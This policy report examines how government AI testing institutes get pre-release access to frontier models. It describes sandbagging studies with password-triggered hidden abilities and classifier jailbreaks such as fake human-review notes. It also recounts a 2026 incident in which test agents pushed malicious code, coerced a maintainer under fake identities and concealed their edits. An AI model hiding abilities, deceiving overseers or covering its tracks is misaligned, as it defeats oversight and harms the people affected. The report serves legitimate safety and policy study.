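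Earlier work on language models was more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can be enough to undo refusal training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the longer attack would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it.

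A tester with black-box access to a filtered model would report that the ability was missing. With fine-tuning access, the tester could report roughly how much further training it would take to restore it, which a developer needs to know before publishing the weights.

### Abilities that a model hides

"Sandbagging" means that a model conceals its true abilities in a test. A developer could deliberately train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. It could also happen by accident, if training meant to stop a model from refusing requests taught it to give poor answers instead. The most worrying possibility is that a model underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

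Researchers first studied the problem by building models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the input contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also recover the ability to solve other kinds.

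It worked less well when the examples were often wrong, or when the model couldn't imitate them closely. This seriously limits its use for testing a model that may be better than the people writing the examples. The models were also small, with around 7 billion parameters.

In 2025, UK AISI ran a harder trial with larger models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform by imitating a much smaller model. Another team, of three or four testers, had to work out which models were sandbagging. One sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises of a type that UK AISI uses extensively. Oak did well when its list of tools had a two-space indent, which served as its "password", and badly when the list had the usual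 four-space indent.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. One of the honest models was a copy of a small public model, padded with layers that did nothing. The testers had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

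The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained models on a single example of Claude solving a task from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the testers' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They still got only two of the five right, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. The researchers did this training after the contest, and one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

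Fine-tuning was therefore much better at bringing out hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. One honest model also gained 10 points on a science test. Oak gained 13 points from its password and far more from training. Some models scored almost perfectly at noughts and crosses after training, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could win by copying the moves in the example. An institute that only wants to know the most a model can do may not need to know how much it was hiding, but would need to rule out this sort of memorising.

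The results depended heavily on the training examples. Training the models not to refuse brought out none of the hidden ability, and training on unrelated tasks didn't work against a model that underperformed selectively. So access to a version without refusals doesn't replace fine-tuning, because that version may still answer some questions badly on purpose.

Probes gave the testers their best evidence against Cedar in the first phase. But the other team had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives, which triggered the probes, and the testers didn't trust the results enough to rely on them.

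The contest involved one team of testers, and the models they tested had been deliberately trained to underperform. Such models may be easier to unlock than one that had learned to sandbag by itself. The time limits were fairly realistic, though. Four people could work 160 hours in one working week and 80 in half a week, and half a week is close to the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

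### The argument over black-box testing

The general case for deeper access predates these experiments. In January 2024, when outside tests of leading models were mostly black-box, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such tests have limits that more effort won't remove.

Nobody can try every possible input to a model, so the results depend on which inputs the testers think of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as a filter apart from the model behind it. Finding one harmful answer proves that a problem exists, but testers learn very little from harmless answers, however many they get.

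Access to a model's internals helps with several of these problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. Testers with black-box access can only compare its answers to liberals and conservatives, while those who can see its activations can also check whether the activations represent the user's politics at all. If they find no trace of it, they have much stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers. Access to gradients also lets testers build stronger attacks. Researchers first developed some of the most effective jailbreaks of closed models by attacking open models, which they had full access to.

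Casper and colleagues also wanted testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. These can help testers decide where to look.

Black-box tests still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends them as the minimum for an informative audit, because they work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and measure how the system behaves. A model that testers have fine-tuned isn't the one customers will use, and unusual activations cause harm only if they affect what the model does. But this argument only supports always including black-box tests, which Casper and colleagues don't propose to drop.

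Evidence since 2024 supports Casper and colleagues most clearly on fine-tuning, which recovered abilities that prompting missed. Their case for looking inside models is still plausible but less well supported, given how the probes performed in UK AISI's contest.

### Grades of access

Several groups have tried to arrange the tools on a scale. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each including everything in the level below.

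| Level | What testers get | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, checkpoints, versions without refusals, full reasoning, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and filter responses | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, custom training methods and direct access to filters | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

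Testers also get more information at each level. At AL1 they get a list of topics left out of the training data, and at AL3 they get a detailed breakdown of that data. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Code of Practice, though they accept that the Code is open to interpretation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

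The access institutes get in practice doesn't match a single level. None of the institute tests with published durations came close to 20 business days, so by duration alone they all fall below AL1. But OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes details of their filters that count as AL2 access.

The familiar colour labels are even less dependable. If a developer lets an institute fine-tune a model on its own examples, Charnock and colleagues would call this grey-box access, and Casper and colleagues would call it white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as outside-the-box, along with access to versions that don't refuse. An institute that reported "grey-box access" might have fine-tuned the model or only seen some probabilities, so it would be clearer to name the tools it had.

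### What developers fear, and what might reassure them

The most serious objection is that someone could steal the model. A tester who holds the weights can copy them, and lesser forms of access also leak information. For example, researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Fine-tuning can also leave testers with a more dangerous model and examples for making another. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry trade secrets between them.

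A paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts these risks into seven categories, including model theft, stolen logins and access that continues after the test is over. It also rates how severe each risk is for six types of access. Google supported the project, and the paper deals with private evaluators rather than government regulators. But its basic principles, such as giving testers only the access they need and only for as long as they need it, would suit an institute as well.

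Most of the proposed solutions keep the weights on the developer's computers. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, testers can run almost any analysis or training through an interface but can't copy the model. Testers could also write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. The interface must be flexible enough for tests nobody has planned for, yet never return enough information to reconstruct the weights. How to build one was still an open research problem in 2024. Cryptographic methods might eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too inefficient for reliable use on large models.

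It may be easier to bring the testers to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential records under strict legal duties. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently don't think the security problem is impossible to solve.

The time and skill required are harder problems to solve. Finding the right settings to fine-tune a large model can take weeks or months, according to Casper and colleagues. An institute with three days would need working code from the developer and help from engineers who are probably busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreed procedures and a single contact person at the company to reduce the burden. UK AISI has the expertise, since its researchers trained models for both the sandbagging contest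 and the protein study, but a newer or smaller institute might struggle to use the same access.

### What institutes are known to have received

As of January 2026, there was little public evidence that any institute had fine-tuned an unreleased closed model or studied its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed published evaluation reports, wrote that white-box access "has not been piloted by external evaluators on closed source models". Their example of fine-tuning access is OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning service for customers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the same month, describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

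Some other statements suggest that testers had more access, but they are weak evidence. In October 2024 UK AISI listed fine-tuning among the methods it uses to bring out models' abilities, but it didn't name the models, which may all have been open ones. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, refers to "developer-provided deep system access" in UK AISI's work of September 2025. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic described that month was deep, but it covered safeguards, such as filter scores and the reasoning of monitors, and would not have let UK AISI retrain a model.

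Institutes may have had deeper access than anyone has disclosed. CAISI can test models in classified settings, and Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. But such access was probably rare, because fine-tuning takes a long time to set up and the known access windows are short.

UK AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to fine-tune models with published weights, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. It could therefore examine a Chinese model it first saw on release day more thoroughly than an American model it received a week before release. Only the test of the American model would raise its coverage rate.

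## Whose performance does the number measure?

UK AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer offers it and the governments concerned let the developer share it. The institute's staff, security and time matter only once the developer and governments have agreed.

### What has to happen before a test counts

The coverage rate mixes these steps together, but it can also be written as a product that separates them:

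coverage rate = (models offered ÷ releases) × (models cleared ÷ models offered) × (models tested ÷ models cleared)

"Cleared" here means that no government has stopped the developer from sharing the model with the institute.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year and offer 16 of them to an institute. Governments clear 12 of the 16, and the institute tests 9 before release. Coverage is 45% (9 of 20), but the institute tested 75% of the models it could have tested (9 of 12). The next year developers again release 20 models and offer 16, but governments clear only 6, and the institute tests 5. Coverage falls to 25%, so anyone who judged the institute by coverage would conclude that it had got much worse, even though it tested 83% of the models it could have tested (5 of 6).

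Even the last fraction depends only partly on the institute. The developer sets the launch date, which determines how many days there are for testing, and ministers set the budget. An institute does have some influence, though, over whether developers offer their models. AISI wrote in its 2025 review that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". This is plausible, since a company has little reason to lend its engineers to bad testers. But it is the institute's own explanation, and a good reputation was not enough in September 2026.

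### The White House request

In June 2026 the American government temporarily barred foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.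 Neither of the reasons given to Politico concerned the quality of UK AISI's work.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the news "the second blow for the testing agency this month". It's less clear what UK AISI missed. The article's headline says only that the companies could withhold models, while the line below it describes Anthropic as declining for the second time in a month. Neither company confirmed anything. Stan reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as the example. Since Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already on sale when the story came out, UK AISI might have had access to any of them before launch.

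The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned "after 17 days", which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The restriction probably lasted longer, because the White House must have made the request before Politico heard about it.

Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that access came back after AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. If UK AISI's coverage recovers as a result, a good part of the credit belongs to the minister.

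### The model that Anthropic had already held back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported the White House request. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the model was Anthropic's first to bypass the institute before release.

Accounts differ on who made that decision. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model, although it gave similar American organisations access. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the restriction. Either account is consistent with Anthropic's announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners, including foreign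 ones, as quickly as possible.

If Butcher is right, the request was in force by 1 September and lasted about 40 days instead of 17. The official who spoke to Politico called it the policy for "every new frontier model", which also suggests an earlier start. But Jones reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra by then, or the request reached OpenAI later, or OpenAI didn't follow it, but the published reports don't settle this.

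Anthropic either chose not to offer Mythos 5.1 or would have offered it if the government had allowed it, and the difference matters a lot for the first fraction in the formula. A company that expects its government to object may also never make an offer, in which case outsiders can't separate the two steps.

### How far did the number fall?

The official running total can only rise, even when coverage falls. Under the counting rules proposed earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic made three distinct releases in September, if Opus 5.5 qualifies as a frontier model. UK AISI tested the GPT-6 family before release, through Astra, and didn't test the model behind Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. It's unclear whether it tested Opus 5.5, so it covered either one or two of the two companies' three releases that month.

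That is a clear drop from July, when Narayan told Parliament that the institute was receiving pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from both companies and from Google DeepMind. Three releases are far too few to establish a trend, but they show how quickly the figure can change for reasons outside the institute.

The episode comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and leaves the others unchanged. UK AISI's researchers didn't become worse at testing when the White House made its request. On 28 September, with the restriction still in place, the institute published an evaluation in which Astra attacked simulated software projects without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

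The same request may have pushed up the American figures. If the US government reviews every new model first, and CAISI does some of those reviews, developers have a strong reason to give CAISI their models promptly. CAISI's coverage could then rise while UK AISI's fell, even if neither institute's testing got better or worse.

### A pause of the institute's own

UK AISI was also recovering from a serious accident of its own that summer, and this makes the experiment less clean.

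Between 25 and 28 July, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. It did 122 runs on them with seven models. In each run, the model worked as an agent and had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

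In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

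The 21% figure (nine of 43 runs) probably overstates how often a fresh run would go wrong, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, most of them from one agent's single long effort.

Security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour. The institute also cut its own staff off from the most capable models, so for a time it couldn't use the access it had.

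Some of the causes were the institute's responsibility. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

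The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the first phase was complete and most evaluation work could resume. If the pause began the day the institute found the problem, it lasted about nine weeks, much longer than the 17 days usually given for the White House restriction.

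The two limits overlapped for most of September:

| Period in 2026 | American limits on sharing with UK AISI | UK AISI's testing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 31 August | None reported for this period | Highest-risk cyber tests paused |
| September | US review first; start date unclear | Highest-risk cyber tests paused |
| 1 to 11 October | US review first | Most work able to resume |
| After 11 October | Restriction lifted | Most work able to resume |

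The first days of October were the only time when the institute was mostly ready and the restriction still applied. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model meant partly for cybersecurity, UK AISI couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on it anyway. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after the accident. The US government, the developer and the institute could therefore each have prevented a full cyber test of Mythos 5.1, but the coverage rate counts all of this as a single missed model.

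UK AISI's most demanding cyber tests were suspended when OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI had rated at its highest danger level for cybersecurity. Astra still counts as tested before release because the institute examined it in other ways. The institute may also have run lighter cyber tests. The shortage of capacity reduced how deeply the institute could test, which a count of models doesn't measure.

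The count would also exclude the work that led to the accident. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so the July runs came after release and don't add to coverage. Yet they produced what the institute called its clearest sighting so far of autonomy and deception in the real world. An institute that cared only about its count would have had no reason to run them, and after the accident it would have had a reason to keep testing new models when it was safer to stop.

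### What rewarding access might encourage

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A police force judged by arrests can arrest more people for minor offences. An institute judged by its access to models can take similar shortcuts, and so can a developer that wants credit for granting access.

**Shallow tests.** A team with 40 working days could spend 20 days on each of two models or five days on each of eight. The second plan quadruples the count. There is no public evidence that the institute has cut tests short to raise its total. Developers' launch dates explain the short tests on record, such as three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, at least as well as such a motive does. The institute's case for larger computing budgets is also evidence against that motive, because bigger tests leave less money for testing additional models.

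An institute could fill its quota with easy models, such as minor updates or models from whichever companies are most helpful. AISI's focus on frontier systems, set out in 2024, is the right rule for avoiding this, and its work on downloadable Chinese models does not count as early access. But without a list of the models tested, outsiders can't fully check how AISI applies the rule. Most of the known tests are of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but that could reflect which companies offer their models for testing.

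The worry that an institute will soften its findings is harder to dismiss. If a developer can withdraw access at any time, an institute that embarrasses it risks losing that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that UK AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits, so a developer that dislikes one tester's findings can more easily turn to another.

The institute's conduct in 2026 is fairly good evidence that it was not trying to please the companies. It published its incident report a week after finding the problem, named both companies' models and described what they had done in unflattering detail. Its September post on Astra also named the model, when an institute trying to please OpenAI might have waited. The post is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already included results from UK AISI's simulations in its own system card.

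Other work tells readers less because it doesn't name the models. Raconteur reports that UK AISI tested 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do forbidden things. Every model was vulnerable, and the testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Without names, customers can't tell which companies did worst, and no company has to answer for its results. There may be good reasons for anonymity, such as not pointing attackers to the weakest product. It also spares the developers embarrassment, and nothing public establishes whether they asked to be anonymous.

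The public record is thinnest on the terms of publication, including whether a developer can read a report in advance, remove dangerous details, delay it or block it. The first two rights are reasonable, since a report on a jailbreak could help attackers before the developer has fixed the fault. A right to block publication would be a much more serious problem. UK AISI has published some critical findings, but outsiders can't tell what share of them it publishes, because they can't see the unpublished ones.

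Government statements can be less frank than test reports. In coverage of Mythos 5.1, Jones quotes the Cabinet Office saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". This may well have been true, but it did not mention the missing test. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, did acknowledge the lack of access, according to Stan.

A developer that gives an institute only three days of access can still get credit for it by truthfully writing in its system card that a government tested the model before release. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic or OpenAI kept access short for this reason. Anthropic itself disclosed that access to Opus 4.6 lasted three working days, which a company trying to pass off a brief look as a thorough test would have left out.

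Developers gain even more from keeping voluntary access going, because ministers cite it when asked about legislation, as Narayan did in July. A company that wants to avoid a legal duty to submit its models therefore benefits from giving some access to each one, even if the access is too brief for an institute to find much. This can happen without any bad faith, as long as ministers count the models and don't ask how many days of access the institute had.

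### When a developer can't refuse

Under a voluntary arrangement, a high count at least partly reflects developers' trust in the institute, or their wish to appear trustworthy. With a legal right of access, the count would depend mainly on how often the authority chose to use it.

The European Union already has such a right. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check that its developer is complying if the documents it has requested aren't enough. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever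 is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A high number of these evaluations could be a bad sign. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documentation is inadequate or the Office suspects a serious risk, so 15 evaluations in a year might mean that 15 developers sent poor documentation. A count of zero could mean that every developer complied, or that the AI Office had too few staff to test anything.

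The EU's powers are also a poor substitute for access before release. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the right to test seems to begin at about the point where pre-deployment access ends. An evaluation under Article 92 would normally not raise a coverage rate. European officials who want to see a model earlier probably still need the developer's cooperation.

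Britain has no equivalent. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, the minister, Narayan, defended voluntary testing and noted that UK AISI was already getting the models, but said that a law could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Narayan also planned to announce changes to a cyber security bill in October. According to Butcher, these would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. They would not give UK AISI a right to any model.

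A law would have to define what developers must hand over. eWEEK points out that a test could cover only the underlying model, or it could cover an agent with tools, passwords and permission to run programs. The July accident is a good argument for including agents, since a model that could only answer questions couldn't have opened fake accounts.

The strongest argument for a legal right to access is that it would protect honest testing. An institute that can't lose access has much less reason to soften a report, and developers can't claim much credit for access they are required to give. The main drawback is that a law can require access to a model more easily than it can require help with testing it. UK AISI's best safeguard tests depended on weekly meetings, non-public tools and engineers who built special versions of the system. A developer that resented the test could supply the legal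 minimum and answer questions slowly. A well-written law could require some of this help, but it probably couldn't make developers volunteer something that testers hadn't thought to ask for.

British legislation also wouldn't have solved the problem of September 2026 by itself. It could oblige Anthropic to offer a model to UK AISI, but it couldn't make the US government allow the transfer. If American export rules forbade what British law required, the company would have to break one of the two or keep the model out of Britain. In the formula, a British law would raise the share of models offered but might not raise the share cleared.

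The line between voluntary and compulsory access is less clear in the US than the official descriptions suggest. When CAISI expanded its voluntary testing, the administration was also considering mandatory government reviews of all new models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The June executive order then ruled out a licence requirement. But a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that has recently restricted the company's exports and has been choosing its customers. CAISI's access could therefore owe as much to pressure as to trust, even though no law requires it.

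## Does access change what is released?

Early access makes a release safer only if several things happen in turn. An institute tests the model, finds a fault and tells the developer. The developer fixes the fault, someone checks the fix, and the model that reaches users is safer than it would otherwise have been. If each of the five steps after the test succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of tests would make a release safer (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

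The public evidence is fairly good for the first steps and thins out towards the end.

| Step | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| An institute tests the model | Clear for some named releases, unclear for many others |
| It finds a fault | Good evidence: by December 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested |
| It tells the developer | Good evidence for a few projects with OpenAI and Anthropic |
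| The developer fixes the fault | The two companies describe fixes, mostly without counting them |
| Someone checks the fix | A few cases, including one failed check |
| The release is safer | Indirect evidence only |

### Fixes that the developers confirm

The fastest fix on record came from CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI found two new flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites the user had logged in to. The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent hostile instructions. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Because CAISI had attacked the version already on sale, the fix made the product safer but didn't change what OpenAI released.

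UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards before the launch of GPT-5 is closer to what ministers promised at Bletchley. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, so the institute was checking fixes. Some of its reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to retrain its classifiers. One group of faults let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of fix, or how many fixes came before a launch.

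The institutes' testers found that they could get harmful content past Anthropic's early classifiers simply by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. Anthropic patched this fault. Another attack encoded a harmful conversation so that the filters missed it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. This is probably the most fundamental change that either company credits to the institutes. Anthropic says that testers found faults both before and after deployment, but doesn't say when they found each one.

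UK AISI's director, Beaumont, wrote that its biosecurity testing with the two companies revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. This figure is consistent with the companies' accounts, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities were fixed. It also has the same problem as a count of models, because ten variants of one trick could count as one vulnerability or ten.

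The companies might have found many of these faults without help. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. The best evidence that an institute adds something is from GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to an account of the system card by Penligent, a security vendor. The institute therefore seems to have found attacks that OpenAI had missed or not yet blocked. Inside information about the safeguards may have made this easier.

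OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations before release. But UK AISI expected more testing to find similar attacks, which suggests that OpenAI had addressed particular attacks more than the underlying weakness. Fixes for known attacks also need checking, and UK AISI couldn't check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

### Forty times the effort

The most striking sign of progress comes from UK AISI's tests of the biological safeguards on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards and over 7 hours to get past the newer model's, a 40-fold rise. They only had to find and apply a public attack for the older model, but had to invent one for the newer model.

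The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attributes much of the progress to the companies' extra layers of safeguards, such as new safety training at OpenAI and Anthropic's classifiers, and to their increased efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. UK AISI helped with the jailbreak work and tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so it probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody has published enough to show how much.

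Greater capability seems to explain little of newer models' resistance to attacks. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Deliberate work on safeguards seems to matter much more.

Another explanation for the 40-fold rise is harder to rule out. UK AISI does not name the two models, and they may come from different companies. In the same report, one of two recent models took far more expert time to break than the other on the same kind of request. If the 40-fold comparison is also between a careless developer's earlier model and a careful developer's later one, part of the rise is a difference between companies and not an improvement over six months.

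The comparison also covers one of the most heavily defended areas. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, and some recent systems that UK AISI had also tested could be jailbroken with basic, publicly available attacks. Testing evidently helps developers that are already willing to spend money on safeguards, but it doesn't make unwilling developers do so.

### What backs the claim of "tangible changes"

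In November 2025, Lloyd told the Lords in a written answer that UK AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". In March 2026, Narayan went a little further, saying that the institute's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. Neither answer includes a figure or an example.

The claim is true of at least some releases. UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards for months before GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI changed them in response. The word "models" slightly overstates the effect, though, since most of the changes the companies describe were to the filters, enforcement and product settings around a model. Lloyd's answer names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the detailed public examples come only from the first two.

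Official statements add little independent evidence that testing changes models. NIST says that developers made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work, but both it and the UK AI Security Institute refer readers to the two companies' blog posts of September 2025. The governments' evidence therefore rests heavily on what two developers chose to publish on one day. The posts are credible, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in its own product. But a company can choose which flaws to describe, and it would be much less keen to write about one it had been told about but not fixed.

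In these accounts, access led to better safeguards on models that the companies were going to release anyway. None of the accounts describes a developer cancelling or postponing a launch because of an institute's findings.

### The American restrictions of 2026

Two American cases in the summer of 2026 look at first like exceptions, because the government did limit who could use a new model.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could access them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

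The known trigger for the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was a report by researchers at Amazon, not an institute's test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of the report, and that the researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government and UK AISI had both tested the safeguards before launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own teams, they had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

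The Amazon technique may not have posed much danger. Anthropic tested a range of older models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report and said Anthropic was not paying her, reached a similar view in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She said Fable refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", which she considered normal defensive work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, which makes its side harder to assess.

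An institute did play a part in what followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards first. This is one of the few cases in which the public can follow a fault through to a tested fix, although the fault hardly mattered if Anthropic and Moussouris are right.

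In the second case, later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The White House had been able to preview the model, and CAISI's tests may well have informed that judgement, but the article cites no finding by CAISI or UK AISI.

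CAISI's role is again clearer at the end, when it did additional testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and the model went on general sale two days later. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the company decides when to release. Yet Axios had earlier reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Both accounts can be accurate if approval had no legal force but OpenAI thought it unwise to launch without it.

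The published accounts connect CAISI's tests with ending both restrictions, not with starting them. The tests still have influence, because a company that can't sell its best model until officials are satisfied has a strong reason to help the testers and fix what they find.

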